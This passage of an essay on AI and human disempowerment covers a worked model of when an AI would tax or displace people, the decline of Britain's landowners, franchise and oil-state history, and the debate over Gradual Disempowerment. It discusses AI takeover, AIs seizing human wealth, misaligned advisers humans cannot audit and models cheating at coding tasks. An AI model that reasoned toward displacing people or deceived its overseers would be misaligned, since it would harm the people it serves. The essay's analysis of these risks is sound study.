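| 20 | 480 | None; taxing is better |
| 30 | 670 | 70 |
| 50 | 1,050 | 450 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,400 |

If displacement cost nothing, a yield of about 26 would be enough to make it pay.

Patience no longer protects people in this case. At a yield of 50, the AI's income after the seizure (s) is higher than its income from taxes (T), and the inequality would require a δ of at least 1.4, which is impossible. A more patient AI gains more from displacing people, because it gives more weight to the later periods, when machines yield more than taxes. A loss of 90 is enough to deter it when δ is 0.5, but the loss would have to be 2,050 when δ is 0.99. So Thompson's warning about short-sighted AIs holds only while people are worth more to the AI as taxpayers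 than the best other use of what they occupy.

People might try to pay more. If the AI could collect 60 a period, taxing them would be worth 1,200 and the AI would keep them. But if 30 is the most it can collect before people stop working, a higher rate will not help. A superintelligence might be much better than any human government at finding out what each person could pay, which would make people more worth keeping but leave them poorer.

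### What could make people worth keeping

Thompson thinks an AI would value human output because of comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at mining zinc, it might leave the mining to them because its computing power would be more valuable in designing tiny machines or solving problems of interstellar engineering. This is a good reason for an AI not to spend its own attention on mining, but it could build simple machines for the job. It would then compare a person with a simple machine, including the land, food and energy each needs. People can produce too little to be worth keeping for their labor. Olson says hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves because captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to justify the effort of guarding them.

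Losses from conflict could be large enough to change the result. In the example, the AI would prefer to tax only if conflict made it lose the equivalent of four and a half periods of total human output. A war that wrecked power stations and chip factories might cause losses that large. But Thompson's later scenarios assume an AI so strong that resistance is pointless, so such losses are hard to count on there. The AI might also avoid a war by displacing people slowly, for instance by taking a little more land each year.

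The AI might also need people for a while, as the Spanish needed native rulers in Mexico. If its machines yielded only 20 because humans still ran the mines and factories that supplied them, the AI would tax people. Once the yield reached 50, it could displace them. Humans could use the years in between to build other protections, if the AI allowed it.

An AI might leave people where they are for longer if it had plenty of empty desert, ocean or outer space to use instead. The calculation above counts everything the machines produce as a gain from displacing people, as though the machines could operate only where people live. If the same machines would yield 45 a period in an empty desert, moving them onto human land would add only 5. Displacing people would then be worth 195 before costs, far less than the 600 from taxing them. The AI might have less reason to leave people in place once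 it had filled the best of the empty sites.

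## Landowners in the Industrial Revolution

Britain's landowners mostly kept their estates through the nineteenth century, but industry created so much new wealth that the estates came to matter far less. An AI might likewise leave humans with almost none of the world's wealth without taking their property. Some writers on AI conclude that owning everything today will not keep humans in charge, while others conclude that losing that position need not hurt them.

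### How land lost its lead

Estimates differ, but land's share of Britain's national wealth fell from more than half around 1800 to roughly a fifth by the 1880s and less than a tenth by the First World War. An official survey in the 1870s found that fewer than 7,000 people held about four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom.

Landowning families also ran the country. Landowners and their close relatives held roughly three-quarters of the seats in the House of Commons after the Reform Act of 1832, and still had a majority in the 1860s. They lost it in 1885, at the first election after most farm labourers got the vote. The House of Lords, where the great landowners sat by right of birth, could block most laws until 1911.

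Landowners lost their dominance slowly. They went on governing Britain for about a hundred years after the first cotton mills opened in the later eighteenth century, when industry began to grow. Until around 1880, they probably also made up more than half of the country's richest people.

In a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander copied into *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of Capital* (2018), Thomas Piketty explains that the economist David Ricardo's main concern in 1817 was where land prices and rents were heading, though Ricardo had almost no real statistics. Ricardo reasoned that a growing population would need more food from a fixed amount of land, so landlords would collect an ever larger share of national income. Rents did rise for much of the next sixty years. Then railways and steamships brought cheap grain from the American prairies. The price of wheat in Britain fell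 by about half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, and farm rents fell by perhaps a quarter.

German and French landowners got protective tariffs. But Britain had repealed its grain tariffs in 1846, when landowners still dominated Parliament, and by the 1880s most British voters wanted cheap bread. Later British governments also raised the top rate of death duty on inheritances from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent by 1919.

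So industry outgrew land, foreign farmers made land less valuable, and governments that landowners no longer controlled taxed what was left. Only the first is displacement by new wealth alone, and it's hard to say how far the landowners would have fallen without the other two.

Many of the families stayed rich anyway. The Marquesses of Bute built docks at Cardiff and collected royalties on the coal shipped through them. The Grosvenors owned fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, and are still one of the wealthiest families in Britain. In 1895 the Duke of Marlborough repaired his finances by marrying Consuelo Vanderbilt, an American railway heiress. By one common estimate, the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30 percent of England.

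The rise of industry did not spread wealth widely at first. Piketty writes in *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that Europe's high inequality before the First World War came mostly from an extreme concentration of capital. Industrialists and bankers had joined the old elite or overtaken it, while most people still owned very little.

### Two morals from one decline

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that humans living off an AI economy would be an aristocracy of this kind and lose their position in much the same way. His scenario is a slow AI takeoff in which law and property rights survive and humans own all the capital at the start.

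Millidge's first reason is that the important assets change. Farmland gave a steady return, while factories were riskier but could pay far more and expand much further, so industrialists who started small overtook rich landowners. People who own today's houses and companies may likewise not own the assets that matter most in an AI economy.

Millidge argues that nobody can buy a little of everything, even through an index fund, because much of the growth in an economic revolution goes to new firms whose shares are not yet for sale. Some of these firms need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares.

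He also thinks owners cannot charge newcomers the full value of what the owners provide. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could take nearly all of the surplus as rent. He knew much less about what a factory would earn on the same site, so the industrialist kept a good part of the gain. AIs could do the same if they knew more than their investors, and could then invest what they kept.

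Small losses of this kind compound. If the original owners lose 1 percent of their share to newcomers in each economic generation, they still have half of everything after 69 generations. If they lose half each time, they have about 3 percent after five. Millidge thinks that incumbents have historically captured less than half of new value, and that fast growth makes the generations shorter. The calculation assumes that wealth only moves from the original owners to newcomers, but some could return to humans, for example if AIs paid them taxes.

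Finally, he points out that shareholders can usually stop the worst abuses by a company's managers but don't run the company. If the managers were AIs that thought faster and knew more than their investors, humans could lose real control while still owning nearly all the shares.

Kulveit, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, calls this argument convincing and expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. Millidge himself thinks people would probably still live much better than they do now, at least during the transition, and that their long-run survival would depend on how far they and the AIs wanted the same resources.

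Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Assadi's employer Mechanize, uses Millidge's comparison to present the outcome as acceptable. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humans lose most of their relative wealth and influence but nobody robs or kills them. He points out that most of the new industrial wealth did not come at the aristocrats' expense. Many of them profited by investing in industry, and many who did not invest still lived well.

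Barnett then makes a moral argument that we should not deny freedom to a sophisticated mind just because it runs on a computer. This argument is independent of his account of the aristocracy, which bears only on whether those who lose power would be comfortable.

Britain is a favourable example even on the question of whether landowners' descendants stayed comfortable. In Ireland, then part of the same kingdom, the state began lending tenants the money to buy out their landlords in the 1880s. Most landlords got a reasonable price, but their class had nearly disappeared by the 1920s, and arsonists burned several hundred country houses during the fighting of 1920 to 1923. In 1945 the authorities in Soviet-occupied Germany confiscated every estate over 100 hectares without compensation. Barnett acknowledges occasional violence against aristocrats, but a landowner in 1800 could not have predicted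 whether his descendants would be comfortable without knowing which country's politics they would face.

One of Barnett's readers raised a more basic problem, which also applies to Millidge's argument. Wealth moved away from the aristocracy because other people earned wages and profits. AIs might never earn much, because anyone could keep copying them until their wages fell to about the cost of running them. Barnett answers that an AI could gain control of wealth in other ways. For example, a billionaire might build an AI to carry out his wishes and then die, leaving it to act on its own with his fortune. This seems possible, but it is a narrower path to wealth than the one open to nineteenth-century manufacturers.

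### Falling behind without being robbed

Suppose that AIs do get a small foothold. Humans hold 99 percent of all wealth and AIs hold 1 percent. Human wealth grows by 5 percent a year and AI wealth by 20 percent, and everyone respects everyone else's property. The two holdings are equal after *t* years, when

99 × 1.05ᵗ = 1.20ᵗ,

which gives *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.20/1.05), or about 34 years.

| Years | Human share of all wealth | Human wealth compared with the start |
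|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 10 | 96% | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 87% | 2.7 times |
| 34 | 51% | 5.3 times |
| 50 | 11% | 11 times |
| 100 | 0.016% | 132 times |

The table's middle column illustrates Millidge's moral, and the last column illustrates Barnett's. People would also get little warning from the early rows, because humans would still own nearly everything after ten years.

The result requires the gap between the growth rates to last for decades. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander discusses an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that no such gap would exist among humans. If everyone can get equally good AI investment advice, everyone earns the same return, and each person's share of total wealth stays where it was when AI took over the work. If humans and AIs also earned the same return, humans would keep their 99 percent share.

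But humans would have to save as much as the AIs did. Suppose both earn 20 percent a year, the AIs reinvest all of it, and humans spend three-quarters of their income. Human wealth then grows by 5 percent a year, and the table is the same as before. Alexander gives an extreme example. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved $25,000 of a basic income would have $25 million the next year, while a friend who had spent everything would have nothing until the next payment.

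People's comfort would depend on what they needed to buy. After 50 years in the example, they are 11 times richer and total wealth is about 102 times what it was. If machines make most goods cheaply, people can buy a great deal. But if the price of land has risen in step with total wealth, they can buy only about a ninth as much land as at the start, and the same would apply to energy if its supply could not keep up. British aristocrats never had this problem, because food became cheaper while they declined. Humans could protect themselves by keeping the land they needed, but a government that answered mainly to AIs could legally raise land taxes until people had to sell.

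A tax in the other direction could stop the decline. Suppose humans receive a fraction *x* of AI wealth every year. The human share stops falling when both sides grow at the same rate, which happens when

5% + *x*(*A*/*H*) = 20% − *x*,

where *A* is AI wealth and *H* is human wealth. Humans then hold *x*/15% of the total. A yearly tax of 1.5 percent would leave them with 10 percent of an economy growing by 18.5 percent a year, and even a tax of 0.15 percent would leave them with 1 percent.

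These tax rates are lower than those many people pay on their houses. Getting much richer and more capable taxpayers to keep paying would be the hard part. As a class, Britain's landowners had no such income from industry, and after they lost control of the House of Commons, the large transfers were from them to others.

### The quarrel over who inherits the galaxies

In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel expect humans to keep the capital, but worry about which humans will own it. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They estimate that full automation could raise it to about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

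They argue that in practice it would keep rising because the rich save more and can buy better investments. Private companies, which most people cannot invest in, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Since saving by the rich would no longer raise wages, inequality would grow without limit unless governments taxed capital heavily.

This claim is conditional. The essay explores what follows from a model of inequality in which property is secure, and read strictly, it takes no position on whether property will be secure. Patel, who wrote it with Trammell, was less cautious when he introduced it. He said full automation would probably lead to ever-increasing inequality, with the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors controlling all the galaxies. Many readers understandably took this as a forecast.

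Mowshowitz agrees in *Dos Capital* that the conclusion follows from the premises, and calls it basic maths. He objects to the essay's unstated premises, which are that humans will survive, remain the main owners of capital, and make sensible decisions about it while other minds far surpass theirs. Everyone must also respect property on the scale of galaxies indefinitely.

He then argues that if AIs may own property, the highest returns will go to AIs told to seek them, so AIs will end up with the capital. If AIs may not own property, they will find it very hard to do business, and the property system may stop working. Mowshowitz notes that Trammell and Patel consider whether charitable trusts might accumulate wealth over the long term, but not whether AIs might. This is a good objection because, by Trammell and Patel's own rule, the future belongs to whoever saves the most, invests for long-run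 growth and can commit to continuing, and an AI could probably do all of that better than any family.

The second half of the dilemma is weaker. Agents transfer ships and companies' bank accounts every day without owning them, and an AI could trade for a human owner in the same way. But the owner would still have to trust the agent, so Millidge's point about managers applies here too.

Other critics doubt that property would last long enough for this to matter. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares a human title deed to a claim of ownership written in crayon and waved at the sea. Oliver Habryka adds that property has not held up through changes this large in the past. Mowshowitz thinks AIs might act together to seize human wealth if humans lost it too slowly, although Assadi thinks seizing it would make the AIs fear for their own property.

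The British case counts somewhat against Habryka. Industrialisation was one of the largest economic changes in history, and titles to English land survived it largely intact. But people who owned property, often land, still controlled Parliament, the courts and the army. Yudkowsky objects that property owners would no longer have that kind of control in a world with advanced AI.

The best argument that existing property will last comes from Alexander's comment on *On Owning Galaxies*. He says that AI companies currently train their models to follow a written specification, with instructions such as to serve users well and obey the law. If that method keeps working, he argues, the first superintelligences will obey the law as a good remote employee would. Politicians and executives will ask them for advice, and nobody will have time to design a different social order. Money could then keep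 its value because the new system would have grown out of the old one. This argument doesn't depend on AIs fearing one another or profiting from human labour.

Several commenters disputed the assumption about alignment. One argued that current models have not really absorbed their specifications, since they cheat at programming tasks. Lermen replied that companies wrote these documents for chatbots, and that following rules in ordinary conversations is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do if it could take over. Alexander conceded that no existing alignment method works fully, but said that if people survive, someone will have found one that does, and he saw no reason it couldn't be this one.

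Others doubted that the people in charge would protect existing shareholders. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write, a small committee of executives and officials controls the AIs. A reader thought this committee had replaced the shareholders as a ruling class, just as industrialists replaced the aristocracy. Alexander answered that any executive who took power would need help from people in business and government, many of them already rich, and that they might keep money for the reasons people like them keep it now. Britain's history fits this argument quite well, since its landowners gave up power in stages to people who also wanted secure property. Small shareholders have less reason to expect protection, because the committee might not need their help.

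Alexander thinks lasting rule by rich owners is improbable. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, from January 2026, he describes it as a "tiny shoreline" between an ocean of annihilation and a continent of plenty. So he and Lermen disagree less than it first appears. Lermen thinks it's silly to plan for a world where today's shares buy galaxies, while Alexander only thinks such a world is coherent enough to discuss.

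### What the landowners had that humans might lack

The industrialists who overtook the landowners owned the spinning machines and steam engines. AIs are at first more like the machines, because they are capital that humans own. Humanity as a whole begins with all the AI companies as well as all the land, so in that respect it is better placed than the aristocracy was. The comparison between AIs and industrialists works only if AIs come to own property themselves, or to control it so completely that human ownership no longer matters.

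Landowners could also buy into industry, though many were slow to do it. One obstacle was the strict settlement, a legal device for keeping families rich. The head of the family held the estate only for his lifetime and could not easily sell it. This stopped a reckless heir from gambling the estate away, but it also made it hard to move the family's money out of farmland until Parliament relaxed the rules in 1882, after grain prices had begun to fall. Trammell and Patel expect rich families in an automated economy to restrict their heirs in similar ways. A family that committed itself to particular assets could repeat the landowners' mistake, while committing only to a rate of saving would leave it freer to adapt.

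Marriage let the landed and industrial elites merge. The Duke of Marlborough's children were also Vanderbilts, so it makes little sense to ask which side won. The nearest equivalent for humans and AI might be Barnett's suggestion that people could upload their minds to computers and improve them. If that became possible and the results still counted as human, the human share of wealth might not fall much. Unlike a marriage between an indebted earl and an heiress, though, this would require new technology.

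The difference in ability between humans and advanced AI may matter more. An earl who knew nothing about cotton could hire someone who did, check the accounts and dismiss him if they looked wrong. His son could learn the business. Humans could hire AI advisers too, but could not follow their reasoning. That would matter less if the advisers were loyal, but humans would have no reliable way of finding out if they were misaligned. A landowner's steward might cheat him too, but the landowner could get a second opinion from someone of similar ability to the steward.

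The landowners also had about a century to adjust. A reader's comment on *On Owning Galaxies* quotes Tomas Bjartur, who criticizes both Patel and his opponents. Bjartur argues that history will speed up once the minds that shape it think thousands of times faster than people do. Coups and revolutions have cancelled property rights many times, and he expects them to become more frequent as history speeds up. Factories and power stations would still take time to build, which might slow economic change, but laws and loyalties might change much faster.

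Ricardo's prediction might eventually come true. Trammell and Patel write that natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income today, far less than in the distant past. But they expect that share to rise towards 100 percent if robot factories and solar panels ever fill the available space, because machines can build more machines but not more land. People who had kept their land until then might regain much of what they had lost. They would also own what everyone else most wanted, so they would need very secure titles.

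Finally, the landowners had political power to bargain with, and they gave it up gradually. The last power they gave up was the House of Lords' veto, which they surrendered in 1911 only after the government threatened to create hundreds of new peers to outvote them. If AIs could vote, anyone able to copy them could threaten to outvote humans in the same way. Without AI voters, humans would keep their formal majority, but its value would depend on whether governments still needed ordinary people.

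## Soldiers, taxpayers and oil states

Until the nineteenth century, nearly all governments denied most of their people the vote and spent little on them. Western governments then began to extend the vote, build schools and eventually tax the rich, at a time when they needed industrial workers, taxpayers and enormous armies. If they made these changes because they needed people, AI that could do the work, bring in the revenue and fight the wars might lead them to reverse the changes, even if every AI followed its instructions.

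### Votes as a way to avoid revolution

Britain's ruling landowners had good reason to expect that poorer voters would tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote anyway because they feared revolution more than taxes. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first major voting reform, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The reform passed in 1832, after two decades of riots. The next one, in 1867, followed an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park, and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million.

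The rich could have offered poor people money instead of the vote, but that might not have been enough. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich minority governs a poor majority, who can revolt successfully only in certain years. The rich can buy them off in those years, but the poor know the payments will stop once the danger has passed. The vote solves this commitment problem by letting the majority set taxes every year from then on.

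In a simplified version, suppose the largest transfer the rich can make is worth 10 a year to a poor person. A revolution would be worth only 6 a year, because it destroys much of the country's wealth. Each year has a chance *q* of being dangerous, and people value next year's income at 95 percent of this year's. Starting from a dangerous year, transfers that stop whenever the danger does are worth as much as a steady income of

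10 × [1 − 0.95(1 − *q*)].

If *q* is 10 percent, that comes to 1.45 a year, so the poor revolt unless they get the vote. If *q* is above about 58 percent, it comes to more than 6, and the rich can keep power by paying the poor. So a poor majority that can threaten revolt nearly all the time is less likely to get the vote, because the rich will have to keep their promises anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains imperial Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe. Germany got a welfare state early but had no real democracy until its army collapsed in 1918.

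It is hard to measure how threatened a past government felt, so *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) uses revolutions elsewhere in Europe as a proxy, since these could inspire rebels and frighten rulers in neighbouring countries. The 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, for example, preceded reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Between 1820 and 1938, one more revolutionary event abroad was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75 percent higher odds of a major reform, equivalent to a 4 percent chance rising to about 7 percent. Countries ready for democracy might also have been more exposed to revolutions abroad, but Aidt and Jensen calculate that such unmeasured differences would have to be 2.5 to 5.9 times as important as the measured ones to explain the whole result.

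Fear sometimes worked less directly. Aidt and Franck found that political violence affected the British election of 1831, which made reform possible, but that members of Parliament then voted in line with peaceful meetings and petitions in their constituencies.

In this account, people get the vote because they are dangerous, not because they are useful. The two often went together, since workers who can stop the factories are both. But a government could stop needing workers and still fear a crowd. It would lose that fear only if its police and soldiers were certain to obey.

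Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that nobody can take the vote back, because it is hard to exclude people once they have formed parties. But France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, then took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and a coup followed the next year. If automated policing made revolution hopeless in every year, the rich in the model would never have to offer anything. People who already had the vote would keep it only if taking it away were still too hard.

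### Conscripts and taxes on the rich

Extending the vote did little by itself to make governments tax the rich. Scheve and Stasavage compared top income tax rates in 20 countries between 1800 and 2013 in *Taxing the Rich* (2015). Mobilising a mass army raised the top rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, depending on the method of estimation, while extending the vote had no clear effect. Their earlier study, *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), found the same pattern for inheritance taxes.

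The change in Britain was enormous. The table gives the share of income that all taxes took at four levels of income.

| Yearly income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| £1,000 | 5% | 17% | 12% | 32% |
| £10,000 | 8% | 43% | 39% | 68% |
| £50,000 | 8% | 51% | 57% | 91% |

Governments could have paid for the wars in other ways, and the ones most desperate for money were not the ones that taxed the rich most. Scheve and Stasavage, in *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, think governments taxed the rich for reasons of fairness. The state was conscripting poor men while factory owners profited from war orders, so even people who normally favoured equal tax rates could accept that the rich should pay a higher rate. In Canada, the finance minister rejected an income tax as late as April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, unions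 and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth", and the government introduced an income tax in July.

Mobilising a mass army may have raised taxes on the rich more where people could vote. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's analyses, mobilisation raised the top tax rate by 24 points in countries with competitive elections and by only about 1 point elsewhere. In another, the increases were 16 and 11 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Later research found other limits on war's effect. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* reports much smaller tax increases where war had wrecked the country's factories and buildings, because governments wanted owners to rebuild. Dorr and Shin (2020) found in *War, inequality, and taxation* that the rich paid more only where they lacked the resources to prevent it.

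Mass armies were becoming less useful before capable AI existed. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), a study of thirteen great powers since 1600, attributes their rise to railways, which could move and feed millions of men, and their decline to weapons that strike precisely from a distance. Top tax rates on the rich also fell, but governments kept serving everyone else. In the countries Scheve and Stasavage studied, government revenue rose from 20 percent of national income in 1950 to about 43 percent, and much of it paid for pensions, schools and health care. The need for soldiers therefore cannot fully explain why governments serve their people, although these governments still needed workers and taxpayers.

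If fairness was the reason, the loss of military service would remove one argument for taxing the rich but leave others. Scheve and Stasavage say that people also support such taxes when the state has given the rich a special advantage. Voters could use that argument to tax AI companies that had received public land, cheap electricity or protection from competitors, but they would still need a government that had to listen to them.

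### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing ordinary people. Political scientists call these rentier states and suspect that oil helps keep them undemocratic.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on exports of oil or other minerals were less democratic, after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. The pattern also held outside the Middle East, but not for exporters of farm products. Farming employs many people and its profits mostly go to private owners, whereas a mine or oil well needs few workers and the state can easily collect the money.

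Ross considered three mechanisms and found some support for each:

- **Taxes and patronage:** people who pay little tax and receive generous benefits may demand less say in government.
- **Repression:** oil money pays for police and soldiers.
- **Modernisation:** people may become harder to rule without their consent as they move into skilled jobs and get more schooling, and oil can make a country rich without either.

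The first mechanism has precedents in early modern England and France, where kings had to bargain with parliaments for taxes. Ross also cites Jill Crystal's finding that after oil was discovered, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to the merchants they had once depended on. But John Waterbury, another specialist on the region, sees little evidence that taxes there ever led to demands for democracy, though they did lead to revolts.

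Oil countries may differ from others in ways that a comparison like Ross's cannot capture. For example, a weak, authoritarian government might have failed to develop other industries, leaving its country dependent on oil. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by following individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They found that the countries generally did not.

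Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, split the same data by period. They concede that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but find a pronounced curse since about 1980. Foreign companies took most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries gained control of them. This fits the theory well, because oil can free a government from relying on taxpayers only if the government gets the money. But the explanation came after the disputed result, so it is less convincing than a successful prediction would have been.

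O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and freedom. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a 2013 review of the field, Ross makes the narrower claim that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Both could be right, since oil might help a dictator stay in power without making the country less free.

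Latin America seems to be an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil. Dunning argues that a government with oil money has less need to tax the rich, so the rich have less reason to fear elections. Similarly, if AI made a country rich enough, the AI's owners could support everyone else at little cost to themselves and might not bother to fight democracy.

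### Norway, Botswana and Oman

Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969, after 85 years of parliamentary government. It remained a democracy and saved much of the money in a public fund. Botswana became independent in 1966 and discovered its diamonds a year later. It relied on minerals more than any other country in Ross's data, with non-fuel mineral exports worth 35 percent of national income, yet it has held competitive elections since independence. The party that had governed from the start lost the 2024 election and handed over power.

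Both cases suggest that institutions can survive a flood of easy money if they are established before it arrives. Most rich countries would already have old parliaments, courts and a free press when advanced AI arrives. But Venezuela had held competitive elections for four decades before its oil-funded government turned authoritarian.

Norway is also a weaker test than it looks, because its fuel exports in 1995 were worth about 13 percent of national income, and Norwegians still did most of the country's work, paid high taxes and served in its army. Botswana is a better test because its government depended heavily on diamonds, but it still needed human officials and police. No country has yet had a government that needed almost nothing from its people.

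Governments that needed little from their people have treated them in very different ways. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both very poor in the 1970s and later earned about $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. A single autocrat ruled each country for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept most of the money, they fell from 263 to 109.

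Eibl and Hertog think such rulers spend according to the threats they face. Oman's sultan, for example, took power in 1970 during a rebellion and had good reason to win people over. So fear of revolt could protect people whose taxes a ruler does not need, much as Acemoglu and Robinson's model would predict, but only while people can still revolt.

### When nobody needs the citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply this history to AI. They distinguish two ways people keep a society working in their interests. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that society needs people to function. A government that ruins its population loses tax revenue, and soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think the second matters more, and that we overlook it because it has always been there.

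AI could weaken citizens' influence over their governments in stages, without any AI rebelling or even wanting power. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and those that refuse lose business to competitors. Governments then collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from wages. They automate their offices, police and armies, partly because rival countries are doing the same. Officials still sign the laws, but AI drafts and interprets them, and they become too complicated for most people to follow.

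Kulveit and colleagues call people's disempowerment relative if they are still rich at the end of this process. In the worse, absolute form, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. In both cases, the losses reinforce one another. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it solves the immediate problem but leaves people dependent for their living on a state that no longer needs them.

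Some writers call the underlying incentive the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, and focus on investment. Suppose that educating a child costs the state 100 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by 500. If the state taxes those earnings at 30 percent, it gets back 150, a profit of 50. If AI competition reduces the gain in earnings to 200, it gets back only 60. A ruler who cared only about revenue would close the schools once the gain fell below 333. The schools would close even if every parent preferred human teachers, because parents could no longer afford them.

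AI revenue might also be more durable than oil revenue. Oil states worry about falling prices and the end of demand, so many of them try to develop other industries, which means educating people. A government funded by AI would have no obvious reason to do the same. Most governments are still far from relying on such revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

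The school calculation leaves out voters, who want schools whether or not the schools pay for themselves. Rich democracies also spend a great deal on people who will never repay it, such as the very old. So the incentive predicts what a government will do only where nothing else restrains it, and the oil evidence suggests that other things often do restrain governments.

### Could people respond in time?

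Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, doubts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the process would go so far. People could see a gradual loss of influence while it was happening, whereas a sudden takeover might be over before anyone could react. They would also understand the problem better by then, and could use AI to help them deal with it. For example, he suggests that a government could use a tax on AI to give everyone a stake in the market and let them spend only the returns, so that their income would not depend on a new decision every year.

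Such a grant would make people less dependent on annual budgets, but they would still need the state to protect their shares. In the comments on Davidson's essay, someone replying on Kulveit's behalf points out that losing their savings could starve people who live entirely on them, but not people who can still work.

People would also have to act while they still had influence. In the early years, governments would still need their taxes and soldiers might still refuse orders, but the problem would be easiest to dismiss. By the time it was obvious, people would have less power to do anything about it. Davidson's proposal is therefore much more promising as an early measure than as a reason to wait.

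Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the people at the top could lose power. If AI is honest and does what its owners want, it will warn presidents and company heads that they risk losing power. Because only a few countries and companies lead, they should be able to make a deal. He guesses that an outcome in which AI alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

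One of the paper's co-authors replies that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power after which their AI takes over. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others, who could fall behind during those hundred years if they refused. Another reply is that political leaders already ignore good advice. These are plausible ways a deal could fail, but they do not show that it would.

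Davidson accepts that states may lose their reason to serve citizens whose labour has no value, and that this could concentrate power in a small number of owners, executives and officials. For most people, that is the danger *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

### Handing decisions to aligned AI

Davidson also objects to the assumption that people lose something whenever AI makes a decision for them. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If an AI understood what people wanted and was better at achieving it, refusing its help could be a grave mistake. People might even gain control over outcomes by leaving the details to AI, as a patient does by letting a surgeon operate.

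Kulveit's answer depends on whom the AI is aligned with. If a government's AIs serve the president, the country is moving toward a personal dictatorship. If they serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions that none of them really makes. He compares these officials to the British monarch. The tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in what it collects or how the government spends it.

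A reader objects that kings did not lose their power so peacefully. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, others drove out James II in 1688, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered these events. If so, the British example looks more like a takeover by force than a gradual loss of power. It still supports Kulveit's narrower point that a title can outlast its power. Davidson asks why officials who saw this happening would not change the AIs' goals. They might, if they noticed early enough and could agree on what to change.

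Alignment might also fail only partly, leaving AIs that do not seek power but do not fully serve people's interests. Davidson finds this version of the argument coherent but doubts that the partial failure would last, because millions of AIs, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person, could work on the remaining problems for years. They would have to be good enough at the start to make honest progress.

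### Rights that did not depend on need

Rulers have sometimes extended rights without needing to. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that women's suffrage in Britain owed more to changing attitudes than to fear. The suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but they could not have started a revolution. However, women had also done a great deal of the work in the First World War, so the country's need for their labor may have played some part.

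Acemoglu and Robinson think that ideas mattered less in winning the vote for poor men. Educated Europeans were reading Rousseau and Thomas Paine by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden did not become full democracies until about 1918, when both faced serious unrest. Ideas were therefore not enough by themselves, but unrest might not have been enough without them, since a crowd that had never heard of universal suffrage would probably have demanded something else.

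Ideas may also last longer than the conditions that helped them spread. Most people in rich democracies now think it would be outrageous to take away someone's vote for being unemployed. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this attitude also depends on people being useful. Societies whose beliefs badly harmed their own people tended to lose out to others, but that would no longer be true if machines did the work and produced much of the culture. Davidson thinks this is one of the paper's best points, but he expects people to keep choosing what they read and watch, and to copy those whose beliefs make them visibly better off.

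### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

The oil states and conscript armies are evidence about what people in power do when they need others less, but almost no evidence about what AIs would want. A ruler with perfectly obedient AI could neglect the population as Equatorial Guinea's president did, and a misaligned AI could seize power in a country whose government still served its citizens well. An AI that ruled in its own right might have reasons to tax or displace people, but those reasons would depend on its goals and on what it could do with their land.

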